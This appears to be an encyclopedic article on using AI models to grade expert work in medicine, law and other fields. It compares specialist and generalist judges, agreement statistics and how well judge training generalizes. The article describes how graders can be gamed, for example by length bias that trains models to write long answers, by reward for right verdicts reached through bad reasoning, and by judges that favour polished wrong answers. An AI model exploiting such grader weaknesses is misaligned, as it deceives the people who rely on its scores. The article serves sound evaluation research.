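# Specialist and generalist AI models as graders of expert work

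## What are specialist and generalist graders?

A grader is an AI model that evaluates the output of another AI model. It may score an answer, choose the better of two, or attach a label such as "unsupported" to a sentence. Most graders today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and much of the literature calls them "LLM judges". A generalist grader is a general-purpose model that gets its instructions from a prompt and has had no further training. A specialist grader is a model that developers have trained further for a field such as medicine, for grading, or for both. Interest in both kinds has grown because AI models now produce far more expert work than experts have time to check.

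In differential diagnosis, for example, a physician lists the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the opening words of a published hospital case about a 63-year-old man with fever, cough and vision loss. The third diagnosis on GPT-5's list was a bacterial infection inside the eye, spread from pneumonia, with Klebsiella as one of two suggested causes. The true diagnosis was a disseminated infection with a highly virulent Klebsiella. The list was graded by its Bond score, which can be 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, where 5 means that the list contains the correct diagnosis. Their grader gave it a 5, and Buckley and colleagues agreed. It takes medical knowledge to see why, because a program that matched text would find little in common between the two descriptions.

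A physician can grade one such case in a few minutes, but grading a hundred thousand is not feasible. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report that clinicians needed 10 minutes on average to grade one AI-written summary of a patient's records. A differential is shorter and may go faster, but at 10 minutes each, 100,000 answers would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of one physician's full-time work. Having a second physician grade answers to check how closely the two agree would add to that. The best grader in the same study, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary.

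The figure of 100,000 is realistic. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prepared training data for a legal grader by sampling six answers to each question and having GPT-5.2 score them all. They ended with about 39,000 pairs of answers, which implies well over 200,000 scores. By comparison, Buckley and colleagues had 9,217 physicians' scores after pooling seven earlier studies.

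### Forms and uses of grading

The most common form of grading is a score for a single answer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found it in 42 of 49 healthcare studies. Each answer needs only one reading, but the grader has to hold the same standard from the first answer to the last. Choosing between two answers removes that need, but comparing every pair among 30 answers means judging 435 pairs instead of 30 single answers. Many models also tend to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Huang and colleagues therefore showed each pair to the grader twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

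A rubric checklist breaks one large judgment into small ones. One 19-point rubric in Buckley and colleagues' data gives separate credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. In mathematics and other long chains of reasoning, the grader may instead look for the first wrong step. A model trained to score every step is called a process reward model. Graders check the steps because a correct conclusion can rest on a bad argument. Huang and colleagues had models write out their legal analysis before the final answer because the analysis often reveals errors that aren't visible in the answer alone. With any of these methods, the grader may also see a reference answer, a trusted solution to compare against.

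Most graders are used in benchmarks, only to rank models. Of the 49 healthcare studies, 37 used them this way. Graders also select and label training data. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose LLM to select training examples for a family of models specialized in Chinese law. The LLM rated each candidate example from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and the project discarded any example with a rating below 7. Later in the project, a grader supplied training rewards by comparing the model's predicted judgment with the real one. A predicted prison term or fine earned a reward of 1 if it was within 10% of the court's figure and 0 otherwise.

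A grader's error does more harm in training than in a benchmark. A grader that overrates long answers will misrank a few models on a leaderboard, but if its scores are used as rewards, it will train a model to write long answers. Monitoring is the least developed use of graders. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes a jury of LLM graders for continuous safety checks on AI-written clinical summaries, yet only one of the 49 studies in the healthcare review had reached production.

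Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work when there is too much of it, or it is too difficult, for people to check unaided. Using AI models to grade expert work is one such method. Expert work presents both problems, because experts are few and may themselves struggle to judge the answer.

### Three kinds of specialization

People call a grader "specialized" for three different reasons. One is that it was trained on a field's texts, which makes it a domain-tuned model. For example, LegalOne's developers took an existing open model and continued training it on about 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Statutes, court judgments, textbooks and other legal material made up 60% of these, and the rest was general text to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew. The developers then trained it on half a million worked examples and had it practice legal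 tasks. None of this teaches grading, because a model can learn the law without seeing a lawyer mark another's work.

A judge-tuned model, such as Prometheus 2 or JudgeLM, is trained on evaluations of answers. These evaluations usually cover many subjects, without focusing on law or medicine. The training develops the model's ability to compare answers and apply criteria, but gives it no more medical knowledge than the model it was built from.

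Calibration to one panel is narrower than either. PrecepTron, the grader that Buckley and colleagues built, was trained on the scores that particular physicians gave in particular studies, so it also learned how lenient those physicians were. Its developers acknowledge that it inherits the panel's preferences and biases, and that rerunning a study with it reproduces that study's standard without re-examining the clinical questions. They also see an advantage, because researchers could retrain it on the scores of subspecialists or local physicians to test whether a published conclusion holds with a different panel.

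The three can be combined, and researchers use the labels loosely. The healthcare review counts six studies whose graders had some medical adaptation, but these include cases where researchers only prompted a general model to act as an expert, which is a generalist by the definition used here. Huang and colleagues list LegalOne-8B, which was built for law, among the "general" LLMs in their results, presumably because nobody had trained it to judge.

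### How training produces a grader

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, works from finished examples. Each pairs an input $x$ (for a medical grader, the case, the answer and the rubric) with a desired output $y$ (the physician's score). Training adjusts the weights to maximize

$$\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of the desired output, given the input and the tokens before it. The same procedure can teach a model to write legal analysis or to grade it; only the examples differ.

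Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and each new version takes as much storage as the original. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, avoids both costs. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4 the correction needs 98,304. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original and moves away from it only as training requires. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Small corrections are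 also easy to swap, so one base model can carry a separate adapter for each rubric or panel. PrecepTron works this way.

Reward models, which score or rank answers and often supply the training signal for another model, usually learn from comparisons instead of scores. The standard recipe goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on question $x$. The probability that an expert prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is then

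$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) writes as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

an average over pairs in which the expert chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$. If the two scores are equal, the model puts the probability at one half and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 points for the preferred answer raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13; a lead of 2 points for the wrong answer costs 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

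Developers can get a score from a language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts words, with one that maps the model's internal state to a single number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Scoring is fast because it takes only one pass through the network, but the method has two weaknesses for grading expert work. First, the training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Second, the training label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that such a model falls back on surface patterns that correlate with winning and misses qualities that take reasoning to detect.

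A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to the results of its attempts. Huang and colleagues used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several assessments of the same pair of answers, and those that pick the answer marked as better receive a reward. The algorithm then makes assessments with above-average rewards more likely. People can inspect the written reasoning, but the reward depends only on the verdict, so an assessment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason receives the same reward as a sound one.

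### The matched comparison

Many published comparisons test whether any of this training helps by running a specialist and a generalist on the same answers and checking which agrees better with experts. These comparisons mislead because the two models differ in much besides specialization. The specialist is often smaller, older and built on a weaker base model. For example, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models were worse than the other graders at predicting which code programmers prefer. But the two reward models had 0.4 billion and about 2 billion parameters, while the other graders included GPT-5 and several models with 70 billion. The reward models may have done worse more because of their size than because they were reward models.

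Differences in age also distort comparisons between specialist and generalist models. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, point out that the general-purpose Llama-3-8B outscored Meditron-70B, a medical model almost nine times its size, on a public medical leaderboard. Meditron's developers had started from Llama 2, the previous generation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* rightly concludes from a similar result that when models differ in generation, scale and overall capability, the medical models' poor results are not evidence that medical training fails.

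The remedy is a matched comparison between a specialist and the base model it was trained from, so that the extra training is the only difference. Jeong and colleagues did this for ten medical LLMs. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap the other, and tested whether each difference was statistically significant. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did significantly worse in 56.7%.

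Later matched comparisons gave mixed results, and model size may be part of the reason. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), medical adaptation clearly improved models with 7 billion parameters but made one with 24 billion worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared scientific models with their base models and found the scientific group less factual overall, though OpenScholar, which looks up sources, beat its own base on one measure. All of these studies tested how well models answer questions, and the results may not hold for grading, since a model could get worse at answering questions and better at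 marking them.

Even a good matched comparison shows only whether the training helped. In Croxford and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with clinicians from 0.332 to 0.560, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the generalist o3-mini scored 0.818 with five worked examples in its prompt and no extra training, so a hospital choosing between the two would have had little reason to pick the specialist for its accuracy.

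## How is a grader compared with experts?

Researchers evaluate a grader by having experts grade some of the same answers and measuring how closely the two sets of grades match. The result depends on how well the experts agree with each other and on which statistic the researchers choose, since the same grader can score 90% on one and zero on another.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict. It is misleading when most answers are good. Suppose experts fail 10 of 100 answers. Grader A passes everything, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches none of the bad answers. Grader B fails 8 of the 10 bad answers but also 13 good ones, so it agrees with the experts 85% of the time.

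Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and the experts each kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Grader A, $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Grader B passes 79 answers and fails 21, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.79 + 0.1 \times 0.21 = 0.732$ and kappa is $(0.85 - 0.732)/(1 - 0.732)$, or about 0.44.

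Grader B is more useful for oversight despite its lower raw agreement. An expert who rereads only the 21 answers it failed will find 8 of the 10 bad ones. Grader A passes every answer, so the expert would reread none and miss all 10 bad ones. Its grades would also be useless as training rewards, because every answer would earn the same reward.

Kappa has a blind spot of its own, since it counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Consider a Grader C that fails only 4 of the bad answers and 1 good one:

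| Grader | Bad answers failed (of 10) | Good answers failed (of 90) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 8 | 13 | 85% | 0.44 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 93% | 0.50 |

Grader C does better than Grader B on both statistics but passes three times as many bad answers, a difference readers can't see if a study reports only kappa. B is still the better choice where missing an error does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, as is often the case in medicine.

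Some researchers think kappa and similar statistics are too low when one label dominates. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend Gwet's AC2 for such data, because its estimate of chance agreement stays low when nearly all labels are the same. That is a drawback for oversight, where the aim is to catch rare bad answers. In the example above, AC2 would be 0.89 for Grader A and 0.80 for Grader B, even though Grader A catches none of the bad answers.

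### Scores, pairs and ranks

Many experts grade on a scale instead of passing or failing. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against an expert's 5 as just as wrong as a 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that the expert scored $i$ and the grader scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Being off by four points costs 16 times as much as being off by one.

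When graders choose between two answers, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader picks the answer that the experts preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers keep. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model, with those of clinicians, who could also call two answers equal. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.583 with ties included and 0.715 without them. Both figures come from 576 pairs on which every clinician agreed, so they exclude contested cases, which are presumably harder to judge.

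Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Spearman's version uses only the order of the scores, so a grader that marks everything one point too low can still have a perfect correlation of 1. Pradhan and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B, scoring legal research results from 1 to 4, gave the same score as human raters only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07. Its Spearman correlation was still 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73 among six graders. It would therefore be reasonable to use it for sorting search results, but not for deciding which ones meet a fixed standard.

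Whether a specialist beats a generalist can depend on the statistic used. In the same study, the larger version of Prometheus 2, a model tuned for judging, had a higher kappa than Llama 2 (0.17 against 0.07) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.53 against 0.68).

### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree, so a grader's agreement with them means little unless we know how well they agree with one another. This level of agreement is called the expert ceiling. The best-known attempt to measure it in medicine is part of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and for some criteria, several physicians also judged whether the answer met them.

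HealthBench reports the match as a macro F1 score. For one label, say "not met", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cases in which the grader and the physician both chose the label, $FP$ those in which only the grader did, and $FN$ those in which only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for "met" and "not met". Because it gives both labels equal weight, a grader can't do well by always choosing the common one. Grader A in the earlier example would get 0.47 and Grader B 0.71.

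Li and colleagues report in their review of healthcare graders that macro F1 on HealthBench ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. The model agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement between physicians was low. Flipping a coin would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 if half of the criteria were met.

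Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, used a different measure. Three general-purpose models scored answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings. Twenty clinicians scored 56 of the same answers, with at least two clinicians on each. The researchers rescaled every rater's scores to the same average and spread, which removes differences in leniency, and then calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

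$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{answers}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{answers}}}.$$

$MS_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much scores vary from answer to answer, and $MS_{\text{error}}$ measures how much the two raters disagree about the same answer. The ICC is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when the differences between answers are no larger than disagreement alone would produce. It was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. This version of the ICC describes the reliability of the two raters' average score, so it is higher than an ordinary correlation would be. If both raters' scores have the same spread, an ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

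*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version of the study, concedes that 0.47 may look modest and attributes it to the subjectivity of clinical assessment. There are several reasons to doubt the implication that the jury is about as good as a clinician.

BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, also beat the clinicians, with an ICC of 0.44. The journal version states that such metrics cannot assess medical accuracy, so beating the clinicians on this measure is weak evidence of medical judgment. The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for the jury ran from 0.10 to 0.69, and on the 31 clinical notes the jury did worse than the clinicians, at 0.305 against 0.458.

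The comparison was also uneven, because Bedi and colleagues measured the jury's agreement with the clinicians' average but measured clinicians' agreement only with each other. An average is easier to agree with because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each clinician's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance as the quality. Two clinicians' scores would then correlate at 0.50, but a third clinician's scores would correlate at 0.58 with the average of the two, so a model exactly as good as a clinician would appear to be better.

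A grader can agree with experts as much as they agree with one another because it is skilled, or merely because the experts often disagree. The less the experts agree, the weaker the evidence of skill. When clinicians in Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' study judged which of two answers was safer, their kappa with one another was only 0.306, and the model's kappa with them was 0.311. Agreement was so low that a hospital could hardly rely on either the model or the clinicians to decide which answer was safer.

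*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* gives better evidence because its standard was much less noisy and its question was narrow enough to have a right answer. It tested whether clinical summaries contained particular facts and took the majority vote of seven physicians as the answer. A jury of ten models had a kappa of 0.81 with that majority, against 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlap.

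Agreement between experts, which is used as the ceiling for a grader, also varies with the answers being graded. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied the same rubrics to answers from 11 models, and each group made 82,500 decisions. Macro F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers, so a ceiling measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

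### Single answers and whole systems

A grader that misjudges many answers can still rank AI systems correctly. Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, each answer 100 questions, and experts pass 80, 60 and 40 of their answers respectively. A grader gives the wrong verdict on 30% of answers, whether good or bad. It passes 56 of X's 80 good answers and 6 of the 20 bad ones, or 62 in all. The totals for Y and Z are 54 and 46. The grader ranks the systems in the same order as the experts, although it was wrong about 90 of 300 answers and its kappa is only 0.39.

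Random errors shrink the differences between systems, in this case from 20 points to 8, but they preserve the order if the sample is large enough. Errors that favour one system can change the order. If the grader passes 70% of Z's bad answers instead of 30% because of their style, Z's total rises to 70 and Z ranks first despite being the worst system.

Agreement with experts on how systems rank is enough for a leaderboard, provided the grader doesn't favour particular systems, but not for checking an individual patient's summary or rewarding individual answers in training, where each verdict has consequences. Rankings of only a few systems can also agree by chance, since a random order of three matches the experts' order one time in six.

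Researchers sometimes check rankings by swapping graders. The journal version of MedHELM tried seven juries of three models each. Their results correlated above 0.85 on average, and they ranked the same systems best and worst on 12 of 13 datasets. But this only compares juries with one another, so if all of them favoured the same style of answer, they would agree on the wrong ranking.

### When may a model replace an expert?

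None of these statistics says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes or no. It asks whether a model represents a panel at least about as well as the panel's own members do:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them as well.
2. Researchers set one person aside. For each item, they check whether the model or that person comes closer to the labels of the remaining panel.
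3. They calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. They repeat this for every member of the panel and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the members.

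The allowance makes a large difference. Suppose that on 100 items the model comes closer 12 times, the expert comes closer 20 times and they tie on the other 68. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. The model wins with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ ($p \approx 0.02$ before correction) but not with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ ($p \approx 0.36$). Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts' time costs more. The suggested allowance is therefore larger in the fields where mistakes may be most harmful, though Calderon and colleagues also advise weighing the consequences of errors and allow a stricter pass mark in high-stakes work.

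At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, but success varied within a single task. When describing images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A dermatologist needs both colour and shape to assess a possible melanoma.

Like raw agreement, the test can also favor a grader that mostly gives the most common score. Experts rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, did at least as well as the average expert on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all aspects of the summaries, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight to correct for this.

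Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal grader under their test always reproduces the majority vote. A model therefore loses points when it is right and most experts are wrong.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the swap. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Of 201 model-dataset pairs, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% with each model's best prompt.

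One of their datasets, a set of photographs that people sorted into ten categories with 94% accuracy, has known correct answers, so we can check whether the models that pass are the accurate ones. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people agree closely and are mostly right. When people hardly agree, even a model that labels at random can pass, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if chance-corrected agreement is below 0.2.

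### Experts with different standards

Low agreement among experts may reflect different standards, each applied consistently, rather than noise. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), specialists scored about 300 AI-generated product ideas on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Chance-corrected agreement on exact scores was often close to zero and sometimes negative. The specialists agreed more often on which ideas belonged in the better half, but that comparison did not correct for chance. Two people who each chose half of the ideas at random would share about a third of their combined picks.

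Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave a model examples of past scores. For most qualities, the model predicted a specialist's scores better from that person's own past scores than from those of other specialists. If the disagreement had been random, it should not have mattered whose scores the model received. The experiment left out predictions where the model's stated confidence was below 80%, so the advantage may be smaller across all ideas.

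When experts differ in consistent ways, a grader trained on one panel, as PrecepTron was, could agree with that panel more closely than outside experts do, and so exceed the ceiling, simply because it has learned the panel's habits. Averaging across experts can also produce a standard that none of them holds. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, Omar and colleagues found that a model following the smaller group rarely passed their test when the larger group dominated the pool, even though the model reproduced a coherent point of view. They suggest testing the model against each group separately, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

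## Does training a model to judge carry over to new tasks?

A judge-tuned model learns from example judgments, most of which share one format and one set of criteria. The training usually still helps when the questions are new or the answers come from newer AI systems. It helps much less when the format or the criteria change, although some newer training methods seem to reduce the problem.

### The first judge-tuned models

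In 2023, researchers who wanted an automatic grader usually paid for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They had to send their data to an outside company, and they couldn't inspect the model or be sure they could reproduce a result later. Several groups responded by fine-tuning small open models as judges.

They were all trained in much the same way. Developers collected questions, had various models answer them, obtained judgments of the answers, and fine-tuned an open model to reproduce those judgments. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's choices between pairs of answers, and Auto-J on human preferences such as the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. *JudgeLM* (2023) used GPT-4's judgments. *Prometheus* (2023) used GPT-4 more heavily, to generate about 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 questions and 100,000 answers with written feedback, so that the model would learn to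 apply any rubric a user supplied.

The first results from models trained to judge looked excellent. JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, more often than people agree with each other. Its smallest version could judge 5,000 samples in three minutes on eight processors. Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's.

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, ran all four judges on each other's tests in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. The table gives each judge's result on its own test. The figures are rates of agreement with the test's labels, except for Prometheus, where they are correlations.

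| Judge | Built from | Trained to | Source of test labels | Judge | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Vicuna | Compare two answers | GPT-4 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM 7B | LLaMA | Compare two answers | People | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J 13B | Llama 2 | Compare two answers or score one | People | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus 13B | Llama 2 | Score one answer | GPT-4 | 0.864 | 0.742 |

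Prometheus was the only trained judge that clearly beat GPT-4, and it did so on a test whose scores GPT-4 had written. The version of GPT-4 that Huang and colleagues used correlated at only 0.742 with those scores, so Prometheus had probably learned the scoring patterns of one GPT-4 version and one prompt. On each of the two tests with human labels, GPT-4 did better than the judge trained for that test.

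### Changing the format

The judges did far worse in formats they had not trained on. JudgeLM, which had learned to compare answers, had a correlation of 0.398 on Prometheus's scoring test. Prometheus, which had learned to score single answers, chose correctly on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar format, although Prometheus was still far below GPT-4's 84.2%.

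Fine-tuned judges handled new data better when the format was familiar. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was right 68.2% of the time, almost as often as PandaLM itself, and Auto-J beat both at 72.2%. General-purpose models performed consistently across formats. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, stayed within about five percentage points of GPT-4 on the three comparison tests and nearly matched it at scoring. So by 2025, researchers no longer needed a fine-tuned judge to get privacy and reproducible results.

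New instructions often had little effect on the judges. When Huang and colleagues told Auto-J to look for factual errors in answers to questions, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% under its original, general prompt. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. JudgeLM and PandaLM, told to reason before giving a verdict, went straight to the verdict as they had in training. But Auto-J could still follow some new instructions. On a safety test, an adapted prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

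The judges also favoured polished answers. LLMBar, a test of bias in graders, has four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer is more fluent, longer or otherwise more attractive than the correct one. The fine-tuned judges chose correctly between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time on these sets, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because convincing wrong answers are the ones a grader most needs to catch. However, the fine-tuned judges had 7 to 13 billion parameters and were compared with GPT-4, not with their own base models, so the bias may predate the judge training.

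### How fine-tuning can narrow a judge

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, a system that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels and can do little else. To test this, they trained three models on the same judgments. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that could only output a verdict. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that isn't designed to generate text.

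The three did almost equally well on JudgeLM's test, at 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with one another but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.

This is good evidence that a model could pass the judges' own tests without much general language ability. It is weaker evidence about how the larger judges work, since models that learn the same labels well tend to agree with each other.

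The training objective suggests how the narrowing could happen. Suppose a judge's prompt consists of instructions $c$ and material $m$, the question and answers it has to judge. If every training example has the same instructions $c_0$, fine-tuning minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log P(v_i \mid c_0, m_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the correct verdict for example $i$. The loss depends only on what the model does under $c_0$. A model that ignores the instructions can therefore reach the same loss as one that follows them. Nothing in the training preserves the model's ability to follow other instructions, and changing its weights may damage it.

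A judge can also learn shortcuts from its training data. If the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer will be right on 80% of them. It will be right just as often on a test drawn from the same source, and the weakness will show only on a test like LLMBar, where the attractive answer is wrong.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) traced how Llama-3-8B and Themis, a judge fine-tuned from it, each arrive at a rating of a summary. Both relied on the same middle layers. Fine-tuning mainly reduced the effect of earlier layers on the rating, from 0.056 to 0.010 on the paper's measure, and the rating settled two layers sooner. In this case, judge training seems to have refined a process the base model already had. But this is one judge on one task, and the comparison does not show whether the change made Themis less flexible.

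The training method may matter more than the number of tasks. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two judges of images and text, both trained on several tasks. The accuracy of the judge trained by supervised fine-tuning fell sharply when it had to compare pairs in a format it had not seen. The judge trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote out its reasoning first, did much better with the same new format.

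### Newer models and new questions

Even if a developer keeps the format fixed, a judge may have to grade answers from new AI systems. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges grade answers from systems newer than those in their training data. It uses about 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems and a second set of multiple-choice questions covering 14 subjects, including law and psychology.

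Nine models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, the four weaker and mostly older models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five stronger ones 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing which model wrote each answer. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so guessing each time would score 25%.

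The researchers fine-tuned judges from three base models on GPT-4o's verdicts and explanations, using three methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's correct verdicts. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make good outputs more likely than bad ones. Here the good outputs were GPT-4o's correct verdicts and the bad ones were its incorrect verdicts. The third method combined the first two.

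Let $J_{\text{old}}$ be a judge trained on answers from the weaker models and $J_{\text{new}}$ one trained on answers from the stronger models. $\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$ is then the accuracy of the first judge on the stronger models' answers. Future-proofing measures what happens when an old judge meets new answers:

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}}).$$

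The refresh advantage is the gain from retraining, and backward compatibility is the effect of using the retrained judge on old answers:

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}),$$

$$\text{BackCompatibility} = \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}}).$$

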